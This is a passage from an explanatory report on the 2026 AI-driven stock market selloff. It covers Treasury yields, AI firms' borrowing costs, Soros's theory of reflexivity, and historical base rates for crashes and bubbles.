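Shares and yields moved in the same direction in every 2026 row, including the one in which shares rose. The figures for whole weeks in October and November come from EconoTimes' *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls 15 Basis Points as Nasdaq-100 Slides 5.5%* (2026) and *US 10-year Treasury yield falls 0.23 percentage point in week* (2026). Both use the government's official daily yields. According to the US Treasury's *Daily Treasury Rates* (2026), these are based on price quotes at about 3:30 p.m. rather than on trades. They can therefore differ from yields in market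 reports by a few hundredths of a point.

The official yield fell from 5.29% to 4.94% over October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Yields Fell as the Fed Held Rates Steady in October* (2026). AsiaOne's *Stocks fall on AI cash burn worries while bonds rally with oil* (2026) reported that the ten-year yield was heading for its biggest monthly drop in nearly three years. Oil was at a six-month high that day, which would normally push yields up.

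The 10-year Treasury yield also fell around the S&P 500's worst day, 5 November, when the index lost 4.4%. The official yield was 4.95% on 3 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Yields Ease as 10-Year Rate Stands at 4.9167%* (2026). Dow Jones' *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.845%* (2026) called the 25 November close the lowest since 5 November, so the yield closed no higher than 4.85% on the day of the fall.

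The strongest evidence that rates drove the fall comes from 14 October, when a high inflation figure came out and the S&P 500 lost 1.1%. Traders briefly put the chance of an October rate increase above 50%. But long-term yields lost almost all of their early rise before the close, according to Wallstreetcn's *科技股暴跌、美债避险交易卷土重来？* (2026). Shares in CoreWeave fell more than 17% that day as investors worried about its debts. The ten-year yield fell 0.09 percentage points on 15 October, despite a second high inflation report.

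Bank of America's strategists had also seen yields fall along with the Nasdaq on 8 October, Wallstreetcn reported. OpenAI's revenue guidance was reportedly about $20 billion a year below investors' expectations. The bank reasoned that slower AI construction would reduce demand for electricity, raw materials and equipment, lowering both growth and inflation.

The constant-growth formula gives a rough idea of how much investors' expectations worsened. The official 10-year Treasury yield fell from 5.31% on 5 October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Treasury Par Yield Remains 110 Basis Points Above March* (2026), to 4.92% on 20 November. For shares with a required return of 8% and expected growth of 5%, the same 0.39-point fall in the required return alone would have raised the price by 15%. The S&P 500 instead fell 11.6% from its record. With the lower required return, a fall of that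 size would require expected growth to drop by about 0.8 points, or investors to demand about 0.8 points more for risk.

That estimate is too high if yields fell partly because investors expected less inflation, since lower inflation also slows the growth of dividends measured in dollars.

### What else pushed yields down?

Investors bought Treasury bonds for other reasons besides doubts about AI. On 22 October, the ten-year yield fell by the most since 10 March 2023, the day Silicon Valley Bank failed. In MarketWatch's *Treasury yields see extreme plunge. Why investors are ducking for cover* (2026), Robert Tipp of the investment manager PGIM also cited fighting in the Middle East and France's debt problems. Many traders had bet on higher yields, and when yields fell instead, they had to buy bonds to close their positions, which pushed yields down further than the news alone would have.

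A bond rally caused by France or by traders' losing bets is weak evidence about AI profits. It still lowers the yields on safe investments, which should support share prices, so it can't explain why AI shares fell.

Earlier periods when shares and yields fell together were worse for shares than 2022. Wallstreetcn noted that the ten-year yield fell from about 6.5% to between 4% and 5% as the Nasdaq collapsed after 2000. It also fell by more than two percentage points between October 2007 and the end of 2008. The Federal Reserve cut rates sharply both times, but the S&P 500 still lost about half its value because lower rates could not make up for the fall in profits.

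### Had high rates already weakened borrowers?

Interest rates could still be to blame if the damage came earlier. Companies that planned data centers when rates were lower had to borrow at much higher rates in the summer of 2026, and a small fall in yields in October did not undo that. *Buyers step in where angels fear to tread* (Edwards, 19 October 2026) made the point about borrowing costs.

Investment-grade technology bonds yielded 6.2% in early October, up from 4.5% a year earlier, according to 卜. Government yields rose by about 1.2 points over the same year, which accounts for roughly 70% of the increase. The rest came from lenders' greater caution about technology companies.

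The largest companies could afford the extra interest. An additional 1.7 percentage points on $100 billion of new debt is $1.7 billion a year, and Alphabet earned $26 billion in a single quarter.

CoreWeave was in a much weaker position. It had sold bonds at face value in the early summer, and by mid-October they traded below 78 cents on the dollar and yielded more than 15%. That was over ten percentage points above Treasury yields, so government yields explain only a small part of the jump. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, estimated that CoreWeave paid about 9% to borrow and earned about 1% on its assets. If Luria's numbers are right, the company would still lose money on what it borrowed even if interest rates fell by two points.

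Oracle's credit default swaps also kept setting records in late November and early December, when Treasury yields were well below their October peak. High rates had made the weakest borrowers more fragile, but lenders by then worried mainly about whether those borrowers' customers would pay.

Higher interest rates and doubts about profits can also reinforce each other. Yardeni argued that such doubts were raising AI companies' borrowing costs, which could slow data center construction. A project that would earn 8% makes sense for a company that borrows at 6% but not for one that borrows at 9%. If the higher rate leads a company to cancel a data center, its suppliers lose sales, even when the Federal Reserve hasn't raised rates.

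### The recovery after 2022

The S&P 500 began to recover on 13 October 2022, almost seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. It had gained 14% by then, helped by a report that inflation was slowing. The Nasdaq Composite reached its low on 28 December, four weeks after the release, so investors did not immediately see the chatbot as a reason to buy technology shares.

On 24 May 2023, Nvidia forecast quarterly revenue of $11 billion, more than 50% above analysts' estimates, and its shares rose 24% the next day. Seven large technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, accounted for over 60% of the S&P 500's return that year. The boom that ChatGPT started did much to return the index to a record in January 2024, though ChatGPT didn't end the bear market. Technology shares fell further than the rest of the market but recovered almost as fast. The Nasdaq Composite took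 2.3 years to recover, by Kadoa's count.

The S&P 500 recovered from its 2022 fall without interest rates returning to their old level. When the index regained its record, the Federal Reserve's main rate was above 5%, about two points higher than at the market's October 2022 low, and the ten-year yield was slightly higher too. By then inflation had fallen to 3.4%, the economy had avoided a recession, and investors expected rate cuts.

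If the S&P 500 recovered as quickly as it did after 2022, it would return to its record by October 2028. The index needed to rise less than 6% from its close on 2 December 2026 to regain its record, while chip stocks needed to rise 56% from their 6 November level to regain theirs.

Lower inflation would help, but AI companies would also need to show that customers will pay for the data centers. The research firm Gartner estimated that data center operators need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover costs and earn healthy returns, but projected only $3.6 trillion, according to Yardeni.

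Good news about AI might also lift share prices less than it did in 2023. Few investors expected large AI profits before Nvidia's forecast that year, but in October 2026 share prices already reflected that expectation. If peace with Iran lowered oil prices and bond yields, Krinsky's analysis suggests that small companies would gain most.

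## What does Soros's theory of reflexivity explain about the AI boom?

George Soros's theory of reflexivity helps explain how high share prices allowed companies to fund AI computing, and how a fall in share prices could reduce the profits investors were counting on. By early December 2026, the weaker AI companies were finding it harder to raise money, but the largest had not announced broad spending cuts, so the process had not clearly reversed.

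Soros, a hedge-fund manager known for betting against the British pound in 1992, set out the theory in his book *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987). He restated it in *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle* (2013), which the *Journal of Economic Methodology* published with responses from 18 scholars, according to INET Oxford, a research institute.

### Understanding a situation and acting on it

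Soros starts from what he calls fallibility, the idea that people never understand a complicated situation perfectly. They act on their imperfect views anyway, and their actions change the situation. In his terms, thinking has a cognitive function, which is to understand the world, and a manipulative function, which is to influence it.

Soros contrasts "It is raining," which is true or false whatever anyone believes, with "I love you," which may change how the listener feels. The listener's response may then change how the speaker feels.

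*The Alchemy of Finance* expresses the two functions as a pair of equations:

views = *f*(situation)

situation = *g*(views)

Investors try to judge what a company will earn, but the price they pay for its shares can affect what it earns. Their judgment and the company's earnings therefore depend on each other, and neither gives a fixed point from which to work out the other. Soros thought that behavioral economists studied how investors misjudge companies but ignored how those mistakes change the companies. He also argued that the theory of efficient markets left out systematic mistakes altogether.

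In Soros's theory, positive feedback pushes views further from the facts, and negative feedback brings them closer, as when a high price for memory chips leads manufacturers to build more factories and the price falls. Soros considered negative feedback more common and accepted that markets are often fairly close to balance.

### The stages of a boom and bust

Soros argues that every bubble combines a real trend with a misconception about it. His simplest example is property, where the trend is easy credit and the misconception is that a building's value doesn't depend on how easily people can borrow. When banks lend more, buyers bid up prices. Higher prices make the existing loans look safer, so the banks lend still more.

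| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Unnoticed trend | Profits begin to rise, but few investors recognize it |
| Acceleration | Investors recognize the trend, and their buying strengthens it |
| Test | Profits or confidence falter, and the boom may end early |
| Conviction | After surviving the test, investors ignore setbacks |
| Widening gap | Expectations move further and further from reality |
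| Twilight | Many investors stop believing but keep buying |
| Crash | The trend turns and prices fall quickly |
| Partial recovery | Profits stabilize and prices regain some of the loss |

Soros expects the bust to be faster than the boom, partly because investors who have borrowed must sell when prices fall. As an example of twilight, he cites Chuck Prince, the head of Citigroup, who said shortly before the 2008 crisis that his bank was "still dancing" because the music was still playing.

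Tiarsmith (2026), in *Billionaire CEO*, reported that a chief executive took a similar position on AI in October 2026, calling it "the biggest bubble of our lifetime" while still urging investors to buy. This sounds like the twilight period in Soros's model. But he also compared the market with 1997, almost three years before the dot-com peak, which would put the boom at a much earlier stage.

### The conglomerate example

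*The Alchemy of Finance* illustrates reflexivity with the conglomerates of the late 1960s, which grew by buying companies in unrelated industries. Investors rewarded fast growth in earnings per share without asking much about where it came from.

Suppose a company earns $100 and has 100 shares, so it earns $1 per share. Investors pay 30 times earnings, or $30 a share. The company buys another that also earns $100 but costs only $1,000, or ten times earnings. It pays with 33.3 new shares, worth $30 each. The combined company's earnings per share are

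$200 ÷ 133.3 = $1.50

Earnings per share have risen by 50%, although neither business has improved. If investors still pay 30 times earnings, the share price rises to $45 and the combined company is worth $6,000, up from the $4,000 the two were worth separately.

Careful investors would notice that half the company's earnings came from a business worth only ten times earnings. They would pay 20 times earnings for the whole company, which would leave the share price at $30. The boom therefore depends on investors mistakenly believing that the company is growing by its own efforts. But their mistake produces real figures that seem to confirm it, because issuing overpriced shares can improve earnings per share "at least for a while", as Soros wrote in 2013.

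To keep raising earnings per share by 50% each time in the same way, the company must buy a business that earns $200, then one that earns $400, and eventually it runs out of businesses to buy.

A lower share price also makes each acquisition less useful. The next table shows what happens when a company doubles its total earnings by buying another for ten times its earnings.

| Buyer's own price-earnings ratio | Change in earnings per share |
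|---|---|
| 30 | +50% |
| 20 | +33% |
| 15 | +20% |
| 10 | 0% |
| 8 | −11% |

If investors become less enthusiastic and the buyer's price-earnings ratio drops from 30 to 15, the next purchase raises its earnings per share by 20% instead of 50%. The slower growth gives investors a reason to pay even less for its shares. Once those shares trade below ten times earnings, the multiple it pays for acquisitions, every purchase lowers earnings per share. The conglomerate boom faltered in 1968 after Litton Industries, one of the most admired conglomerates, reported disappointing profits.

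AI companies mostly sold shares to build things rather than to buy other companies, but a similar calculation applies. Suppose the original company, with $100 of earnings and 100 shares, raises $1,000 to build a data center that earns $50 a year. At 30 times earnings, it issues 33.3 shares and earnings per share rise 12.5%, to $1.13. At 15 times earnings, it must issue 66.7 shares and earnings per share fall 10%, to $0.90. A fall in the share price between June and November can therefore turn a project that would have helped shareholders into one that hurts them, even if the data center is the same.

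Unlike a conglomerate's acquisitions, which added nothing to the economy, a data center adds computing power that customers can use regardless of the owner's share price.

### How traders applied the idea in 2026

Some traders were already using Soros's term before the selloff. In late July, Rich Privorotsky, who runs a trading desk at Goldman Sachs, described three reflexive loops in the markets, according to Wallstreetcn.

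One feedback loop connected oil prices with politics. Investors expected President Trump to act if oil became too expensive, and this expectation supported share prices. Privorotsky argued that the longer Trump waited, the more the market itself would have to force the outcome.

The other two loops concerned AI. Alphabet had raised its planned capital spending for 2026 above $200 billion, and bonds that financed AI data centers had fallen sharply. Privorotsky thought buying shares in the largest cloud companies had become a bet that their revenue would surge before their spending peaked.

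Privorotsky was still worried about this in late October. 金融界's *高盛策略师建议有选择配置AI资产，高盛对反弹仍持谨慎* (2026), an AI-written summary of Goldman's views, reported that he wanted companies to show that their order backlogs were turning into revenue. He also thought that how quickly they stopped losing cash could strongly affect a nervous credit market.

Privorotsky's colleague Bobby Molavi valued everything tied to AI at $25 trillion to $30 trillion, much of which depended on investment continuing to grow (李, *高盛：AI资本开支周期逼近拐点，美股三大风险信号已亮两盏*, Wallstreetcn, October). Molavi noted that share prices usually peak before capital spending does. He watched for share prices moving away from actual profits, lenders demanding more from AI borrowers, and slower growth in capital spending. The first two had already appeared.

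Goldman forecast that growth in the largest cloud companies' capital spending would peak at 116% a year in the third quarter of 2026 and fall to a little over 20% by the end of 2027. For example, $100 of spending that grew by 116% one year and 22% the next would rise by $116 to $216, then by about $48 to $264. Suppliers would still sell more than ever, but their shares could fall if investors had expected sales to keep doubling.

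### From share prices to computing and back

A reflexive account of the AI boom needs four links. High share prices have to let companies pay for computing, the computing has to produce better AI models, the models have to bring in revenue, and the revenue has to support share prices.

A company's share price affects how easily it can fund computing by selling shares. Meta planned to sell shares to pay for AI, and both Meta and Alphabet had switched from buying back shares to issuing them, according to Lichtenberg. If its share price fell by 20%, Meta would have to sell 25% more shares to raise the same amount.

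But the giants got most of their money from their own businesses. Even Alphabet paid for roughly four-fifths of its third-quarter purchases of property and equipment with cash from its operations. CoreWeave and the companies that develop AI models depended much more on investors.

Earlier research suggests this difference matters. *When Does the Market Matter?* (Baker, Stein and Wurgler, 2003) ranked American companies by how much they depended on selling shares to finance investment. Investment by the most dependent fifth was almost three times as sensitive to share prices as investment by the least dependent fifth.

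*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that language models predicted text more accurately when developers trained them with more computing power. Ten times as much computing reduced the error by about 11%. This is good evidence that more computing improves models, but customers may not pay ten times as much for the improvement.

**From better models to revenue.** Microsoft's cloud business grew rapidly, which shows that demand for computing was strong. It is less clear that the final users were earning more as a result. Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan found that profits had grown sharply at companies that supplied AI infrastructure, but that businesses that adopted AI had not yet shown a similar advantage, EconoTimes reported on 3 November.

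Some of the revenue also came from investors rather than users. If an AI developer raises $10 billion by selling shares and spends $6 billion of it on computing, a cloud company records $6 billion of revenue. That revenue would shrink if investors stopped buying the developer's shares, even though it looks like independent evidence of demand. Chip makers that invested in their own customers added to this problem.

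Soros described a similar mistake in the international debt crisis of 1982. Banks compared the debts of countries such as Brazil with their output or exports to judge whether the countries could repay. More lending improved those ratios, which encouraged the banks to lend more. The banks treated the ratios as objective, although their own loans had changed them. The lending boom collapsed after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply in the early 1980s.

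The link from revenue to share prices had weakened by October, so good results were doing less to keep the boom going. Companies that beat profit forecasts in the previous quarter had outperformed the S&P 500 by only 0.35 percentage points, compared with a historical average of 0.95, according to Goldman figures in 许's *对冲基金减持科技股，Mag 7持仓却创历史新高！*. The memory-chip maker Micron reported that earnings per share had grown about elevenfold, but its shares barely responded.

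### Was the process running backward?

Bank of America asks fund managers each month whether they hold more or less of a sector than their benchmark, the index they measure their results against. The net overweight is the percentage who hold more minus the percentage who hold less. If 45% hold more technology than their benchmark and 8% hold less, the net overweight is 37%.

In the November survey, published on the 17th, the net overweight in technology fell to 12% from 37% in October, the biggest one-month drop since June 2006. Managers who were overweight in technology still outnumbered those who were underweight.

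In a reflexive decline, selling like this lowers share prices, which makes it harder for companies to raise money, and some cancel data centers. Their suppliers then earn less, which gives fund managers another reason to sell. The survey is evidence only for the first step. It also doesn't show how much of the earlier fall the managers caused, since many of them probably sold because prices had already dropped.

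The previous drop of this size was a poor predictor of what came next. The S&P 500 had fallen about 8% in May and June 2006, but then rose for most of the next sixteen months. After the November 2026 survey, the S&P 500 fell until 20 November and then regained about half its losses.

Raising money had become harder before October. Sales of new shares by US companies fell from $252 billion in the second quarter to $93 billion in the third, and some sellers withdrew their offerings, according to 李. SpaceX's June offering probably accounts for part of the drop, but the number of offerings also fell, from 65 in May to 24 in September.

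By 23 October, several companies showed signs of trouble. 赵 (2026) reported in *AI崩了、法国爆了，高盛推荐“对冲策略”* that the price of credit default swaps on Meta's debt had reached a record and that Tesla had cut its capital spending. The research firm Bernstein estimated that CoreWeave still had to find $76 billion, as the theory would predict for a company that depended on outside money.

Other evidence points the opposite way. In October, Meta raised the lower end of its 2026 capital-spending forecast to $135 billion, although its free cash flow had turned negative. According to Wallstreetcn, Goldman noted late that month that analysts had not cut their profit forecasts for the largest cloud companies since July. Investors also bought Anthropic's huge share offering in the middle of the November selloff, so they had not stopped financing AI.

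EconoTimes reported on 3 November that large technology companies' AI spending was falling along with their suppliers' shares. The article gave no figures, and the claim conflicts with Meta's forecast. Goldman expected spending to grow more slowly, not to fall.

Negative feedback may also have limited the damage. Goldman argued that AI was both the most popular investment and the main reason capital was becoming more expensive. It thought long-term bond prices rose after the OpenAI news of 8 October because investors expected AI companies to borrow less. Lower bond yields make the remaining data centers cheaper to finance, though they help little if lenders doubt that a particular company can repay.

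Torsten Sippel, a trader at the bank UBS, had a simpler explanation for the mid-October fall, according to Wallstreetcn. He said too many investors held the same shares and had to sell them at once, even though the companies' businesses hadn't changed. Chip stocks did rebound by 1.6% on 19 October, after eight days of losses, but they lost about four times as much three days later. Forced selling probably explains some of the worst days, but it cannot easily explain why CoreWeave's lenders wanted a yield of more than 15%.

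### Can the theory be wrong?

The theory doesn't predict when a boom will turn to bust, which makes it hard to use. During the dot-com boom, the main hedge fund at Soros's own firm bet against internet shares in early 1999 and lost heavily as they kept rising. The fund then bought technology shares, recovered its losses by the end of the year, and lost money again when the shares collapsed in the spring of 2000.

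A more basic objection is that the theory can fit almost any outcome. Soros allows negative feedback to stop a boom at any point, so an investor can wait to see whether AI shares recover or keep falling before deciding whether November 2026 was a test that the boom survived or the start of the crash.

Soros accepted part of this criticism. He had studied under the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that a theory is scientific only if some observation could prove it false. Soros wrote in 2013 that, by that standard, his own theory and the theory of efficient markets were both "pseudo-scientific".

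Soros replied that social events can't be predicted the way physical events can. Investors, unlike atoms, may change their behavior when someone publishes a theory about them. Two markets with the same profits and interest rates can also behave differently because their investors hold different beliefs, which nobody can observe directly. He thought people could still recognize a trend, and a change in it, without being able to say when the change would come.

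Soros treated his own trades as experiments. When prices moved against him, he reconsidered his view and either took the loss or increased the bet. He offered his record as evidence that the method worked, but one investor's success could be due to skill, judgment and luck rather than the theory. He also admitted that his approach had failed in private companies, whose shares he could not easily sell.

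In a note at the end of the paper, Soros softened his division between natural and social science. After a workshop in October 2013, he agreed that the two had much in common and that strictly separating them might do more harm than good in the long run.

### Don't economists already study feedback?

Economists have studied many of these effects without using Soros's term. James Tobin argued in 1969 that companies invest more when the stock market values their assets above the cost of building new ones. In *Credit Cycles* (1997), Kiyotaki and Moore modeled how a fall in land prices reduces what companies can borrow against their land, so they buy less land and its price falls further.

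A simple model captures the basic idea. Suppose a $1 change in a share's price changes the value of the company by enough to move the price by another *k* dollars. Those *k* dollars move it again, and the total change is

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

If *k* is 0.5, a $1 fall becomes a $2 fall, and if *k* is 0.9, it becomes a $10 fall. If *k* is 1 or more, the process doesn't settle by itself. An economist can try to estimate *k*, and the estimate can be proved wrong, which is an advantage over a theory that describes the feedback only in words.

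Standard models allow people to make mistakes, but Frydman and Goldberg (2013), in *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory*, agreed with Soros that they leave out a deeper uncertainty, in which nobody can list the possible outcomes or calculate their chances. Frydman and Goldberg thought economists could include that uncertainty in their models and still test them against evidence.

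The simple model holds *k* constant, but Soros would object that it changes with investors' beliefs. In October 2026, a disappointing report from OpenAI moved both shares and bonds. The same report might have hardly moved the market in 2025, when investors were more confident. The disagreement is therefore more about whether anyone can measure feedback before it matters than about whether it exists.

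### What would count against a reflexive account of AI?

A fall in AI spending after a fall in share prices would not be enough to confirm the theory. Share prices might drop first because investors correctly expect customers to want less computing, in which case the drop would not be the cause of the spending cuts.

Comparing companies would be a better test. If share prices affect investment, companies that need outside money, such as CoreWeave and Oracle, should cut their plans more than companies that can pay from their own profits, even when their data centers are equally busy. If the two groups cut by similar amounts, weaker demand would be the better explanation. If AI shares stayed far below their highs through 2027 and neither group cut its plans, the account would be wrong about this boom.

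The test will take time because companies order chips and sign construction contracts long in advance. Spending in November 2026 mostly followed decisions made when share prices were higher. Spending plans for 2027 and 2028 will be more informative, especially those of companies that have to raise new money to fund them.

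## How well do past crashes predict the next one?

Past crashes are little help in predicting when the next one will come, and a list of them makes a crash seem more likely than it is. Analysts chose 1929, 2000, 2008 and 2022 because share prices fell, which leaves out similar markets that kept rising. Researchers who include those markets find that a very steep rise in an industry's shares makes a crash more likely, but nearly half of these industries don't crash within two years.

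### Similar markets that kept rising

A list of crashes can show how many of them followed heavy borrowing, but it leaves out the years when people borrowed heavily and no crash came. An investor needs to count those years too to estimate how often heavy borrowing is followed by a crash.

| Date | Warning sign at the time | What the S&P 500 did next |
|---|---|---|
| March 1955 | The Dow had just passed its 1929 peak, and the Federal Reserve was raising the minimum deposit for margin loans | Rose more than a third by August 1956 |
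| December 1996 | CAPE of about 28, the highest since 1929 | Doubled by March 2000 |
| January 2018 | CAPE of 33, above its September 1929 level, with interest rates rising | Fell 20% late that year, but was about 40% higher after five years |
| March 2026 | About 42% of members at least 20% below their 52-week highs | Recovered and set the record of 6 October |

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who had written a history of the 1929 crash, told a Senate committee in March 1955 that another crash was possible. Even at the lowest point of the 1957 bear market, the S&P 500 was higher than when he testified.

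None of the four earlier markets had every warning sign seen in October 2026, but they also differed from one another in which signs they had. CAPE was only 27 at the October 2007 peak, for example.

Lists of recoveries have the same fault. In March 2026, Advisor Perspectives compared the market with six earlier dates when at least 40% of S&P 500 members were in a bear market and the index had fallen sharply. The index gained an average of 14.6% over the year after those dates. But they included October 2002, March 2009 and March 2020, all months in which a long or steep decline ended. Most stocks were also in a bear market in October 2008, and anyone who bought then faced five more months of losses. The article also reports gains in 75% of the six cases, which can't be right because 75% of six is 4.5.

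### How often does a small fall become a large one?

A base rate is the share of all comparable cases, including the uneventful ones, that ended a certain way. Three counts give different rates for falls in the S&P 500.

| Count | Falls included | Counted as large | Became large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadoa, since 1928 | At least 6% | More than 15% | 16 of 56, or 29% |
| Reuters, since 1929 | At least 10% | At least 20% | 22 of 56, or 39% |
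| Advisor Perspectives, since the Second World War | Corrections | Bear markets | 12 of 48, or 25% |

The two totals of 56 are a coincidence. Kadoa treats everything between one record close and the next as a single fall, so it counts the 25 years after September 1929 once and includes the 2011 decline in the fall that began in 2007. Reuters' *S&P 500 correction in six charts*, published in March 2025 with data from Yardeni Research, must count several bear markets between records, because it lists 22 bear markets while Kadoa lists only 16 falls of more than 15%.

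The thresholds matter too. The 19% fall of April 2025 is a large one by Kadoa's rule but not quite a bear market.

The two counts must define their cases differently, because subtracting the postwar cases from the Reuters count would leave ten bear markets among only eight corrections, which is impossible. The lower postwar rate therefore isn't simply due to leaving out the Depression.

Even a single count is imprecise. If the 56 falls were independent, a count of 16 of the 56 would be consistent with a true rate from about 18% to 42%.

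The appropriate base rate also changes as a fall deepens. On 6 November 2026, when the S&P 500 was about 6% below its record, Kadoa's 29% was a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that the fall would pass 15%. By 20 November the index was down 11.6%, so past falls that had stopped at 7% or 8% were no longer comparable. If, for example, 30 of the 56 past falls had gone beyond 11.6%, and 16 of those had passed 15%, the chance would have been 16 in 30, or 53%.

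According to Reuters, corrections that stopped short of a bear market averaged a 13.8% decline, while bear markets averaged 35.6%.

### How much should a warning sign change a forecast?

Suppose that a sign appears before 80% of large falls and also in 30% of other cases. Both percentages are invented for illustration. Out of 100 falls that reach 6%, about 29 become large, and the sign appears in roughly 23 of those. It also appears in about 21 of the 71 falls that stay small. When the sign is present, the chance of a large fall is therefore

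(0.80 × 29) ÷ (0.80 × 29 + 0.30 × 71) = 52%

When the sign is absent, the chance drops to about 10%.

A list of four crashes can supply only the 80% figure, which is the share of crashes in which the sign appeared. If the sign also appeared in 80% of the cases without a crash, it would not help predict one, and the risk would stay at 29%.

A second sign with the same percentages would raise the risk from 52% to 74%, but only if it added independent information. High CAPE, rapid growth in margin debt and heavy share issuance all tend to appear late in a boom, so an investor who treats them as separate warnings counts some evidence more than once.

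### What happened after markets doubled

In *Bubble Investing*, Goetzmann (2015) studied what followed booms in 41 national stock markets between 1900 and 2014. Adjusted for inflation, markets doubled within a calendar year 58 times and over three years 346 times.

| Starting point | Halved the next year | Down by half after five years | Doubled after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year doubling | 6.9% | 17.2% | 22.4% |
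| Three-year doubling | 4.6% | 9.8% | 16.5% |
| Any year | 2.1% | 8.5% | 16.9% |

Goetzmann found that a market that had doubled in one year was about twice as likely as usual to be down by half five years later, but it was still more likely to have doubled again. He included markets that didn't survive, and recorded a 99% loss for shareholders when a government seized private companies.

But his definition of a crash leaves out 1929. American shares doubled in the three years to the end of 1928, then lost 60% by the end of 1931. By the end of 1933 they had recovered to 36% below their 1928 level, so they don't meet his test of having halved after five years. The American boom of the late 1990s doesn't count either. The low crash rates therefore partly reflect a strict definition that excludes some very large losses.

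The S&P 500 had risen about 81% in the three years before its October 2026 record. *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) identifies 158 months in which the market had risen at least 75% over the previous three years. Within five years, the market gained another 75% after 30 of those months and lost the entire earlier gain after 29. Losing its entire three-year gain would take the S&P 500 45% below its 2026 record, to about 4,300.

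With a lower threshold of 50%, further booms outnumbered full reversals 144 to 50. But these months come from only a handful of separate booms, and Goetzmann and colleagues wrote that precise odds from so few cases "should be treated as anecdote, not evidence".

### Industries that doubled

*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) studied industries instead of whole markets, which provided more booms to compare. The title refers to Eugene Fama, an economist who doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance. The paper found 40 run-ups between 1928 and 2012 in which an American industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points.

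A crash here means that an industry's shares fell at least 40% from any point within the two years after a run-up. That happened after 21 of the 40 run-ups, or 53%, compared with 14% for an industry in an ordinary two-year period. Crashes were more likely after steeper run-ups.

| Minimum two-year gain | Run-ups | Crashed within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% |
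| 125% | 21 | 76% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% |

Yet Fama was right that a doubling did not predict poor returns on average. The 21 industries that crashed returned −42% on average over two years, and the other 19 returned 46%, so the overall average was about zero, which matched the wider market's return. Software shares rose another 128% in the two years after August 1978, and healthcare shares rose 124% after April 1980.

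A run-up was more likely to end in a crash when volatility and share issuance rose, prices accelerated, and newer companies gained the most. The return of heavy issuance in 2026, which Owen Lamont considered the main evidence for a bubble, fits this pattern. In the American data, fast sales growth did not distinguish the industries that crashed from those that didn't, so Nvidia's doubling revenue is less reassuring than it seems.

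Some of the 40 run-ups belonged to the same booms, so they don't count as 40 separate pieces of evidence. Four of the crashes followed run-ups identified in 1928 and 1929, and five followed run-ups identified in 1999 and 2000. The result was similar in other countries, where crashes followed half of 107 run-ups, but many of those run-ups also belonged to the same worldwide booms.

The crash rate is much higher than in Goetzmann's study of national markets, partly because a single industry is usually more volatile than a whole market and partly because Greenwood and colleagues counted any 40% fall, even one that soon reversed. Chip shares had fallen 36% by 6 November 2026, which was close to a crash by this definition.

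The two research teams disagree about what tends to follow a boom. Greenwood and colleagues found that a steep rise made a crash more likely but did not raise the chance of another boom. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler defined a boom over a shorter period, as a doubling within twelve months, and found that both outcomes became more likely. If they are right, a boom mainly shows that an industry's shares are volatile rather than too expensive.

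### Can rational investors cause a boom and a crash?

The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argued that technology shares can soar and collapse even if all investors are rational. Part of their argument follows from the constant-growth formula for share prices. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) illustrates the formula with a share that pays $1 a year when investors require a 10% return.

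| Dividend growth investors expect | Price of the share |
|---|---|
| 5%, with certainty | $20.00 |
| 4% or 6%, equally likely | $20.83 |
| 1% or 9%, equally likely | $55.56 |
| 1% (60% chance) or 9% (40% chance) | $46.67 |

Average growth is 5% in the first three rows, but uncertainty raises the price because the good outcome is worth much more than the bad one. The share is worth $100 at 9% growth and $11 at 1%.

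Reducing the chance of fast growth from 50% to 40% lowers the price by 16%. If investors instead learn that growth will be exactly 5%, which was already their average forecast, the price falls 64%, from $55.56 to $20.

Pástor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, applied this idea to the Nasdaq's peak in March 2000. In one example, investors require a 20% return and pay 50 times the next dividend for a share. That price is justified if they are certain that dividends will grow 18% a year forever, or if they expect average growth of only about 13% but are unsure of it, with a standard deviation of four percentage points.

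That example depends on including an extreme growth rate of 19.99%, just below the 20% at which the formula gives an infinite price. Their full model, in which competition eventually removes a company's unusually high profits, is more realistic. It still needed a great deal of uncertainty to explain Nasdaq prices, but they judged the amount plausible because it also matched how wildly the shares moved. They did not claim that every investor in 2000 was rational.

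*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) gives another reason prices can fall. At first, a new technology has little effect on the rest of the economy, so investors can limit their risk by also owning other shares. If the technology succeeds, the whole economy comes to depend on it, and owning other shares protects investors less. They then demand a higher return, which can push share prices down even though the technology works.

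They also saw a selection problem in the history of technology booms. Researchers study technologies they know succeeded, but investors at the time didn't know which ones would.

In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, Gutierrez and Ready (2026) reran the 2009 model and found that its main version produced a boom and bust only if the decision whether to adopt the technology had to come on one fixed date. When adoption could happen at any time, share prices rose steadily.

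They also tested the theory's prediction that shares fall while profits are still improving. Profits and share prices fell together in the dot-com crash, and AI companies' profits and share prices rose together between October 2022 and December 2025.

Nvidia's stock fell in November 2026 while its profits were still growing fast, which looks more like what the theory predicts. But one company isn't a fair test, and investors may have expected AI profits to disappoint later. The fall in Treasury yields also suggests that investors expected weaker growth.

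### Statistical tests for bubbles

Some economists look for bubbles in the pattern of prices alone. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) sets out the usual test, which in simplified form fits this equation to past data:

change in *y* = α + β × previous value of *y* + random movement

Here *y* is a share price or a ratio such as price to earnings. If β is zero, a high value of *y* is no more likely to rise than a low one. If β is above zero, *y* tends to rise faster the higher it gets, which economists call explosive behavior. Economists repeat the calculation over many start and end dates to find when such behavior began and ended.

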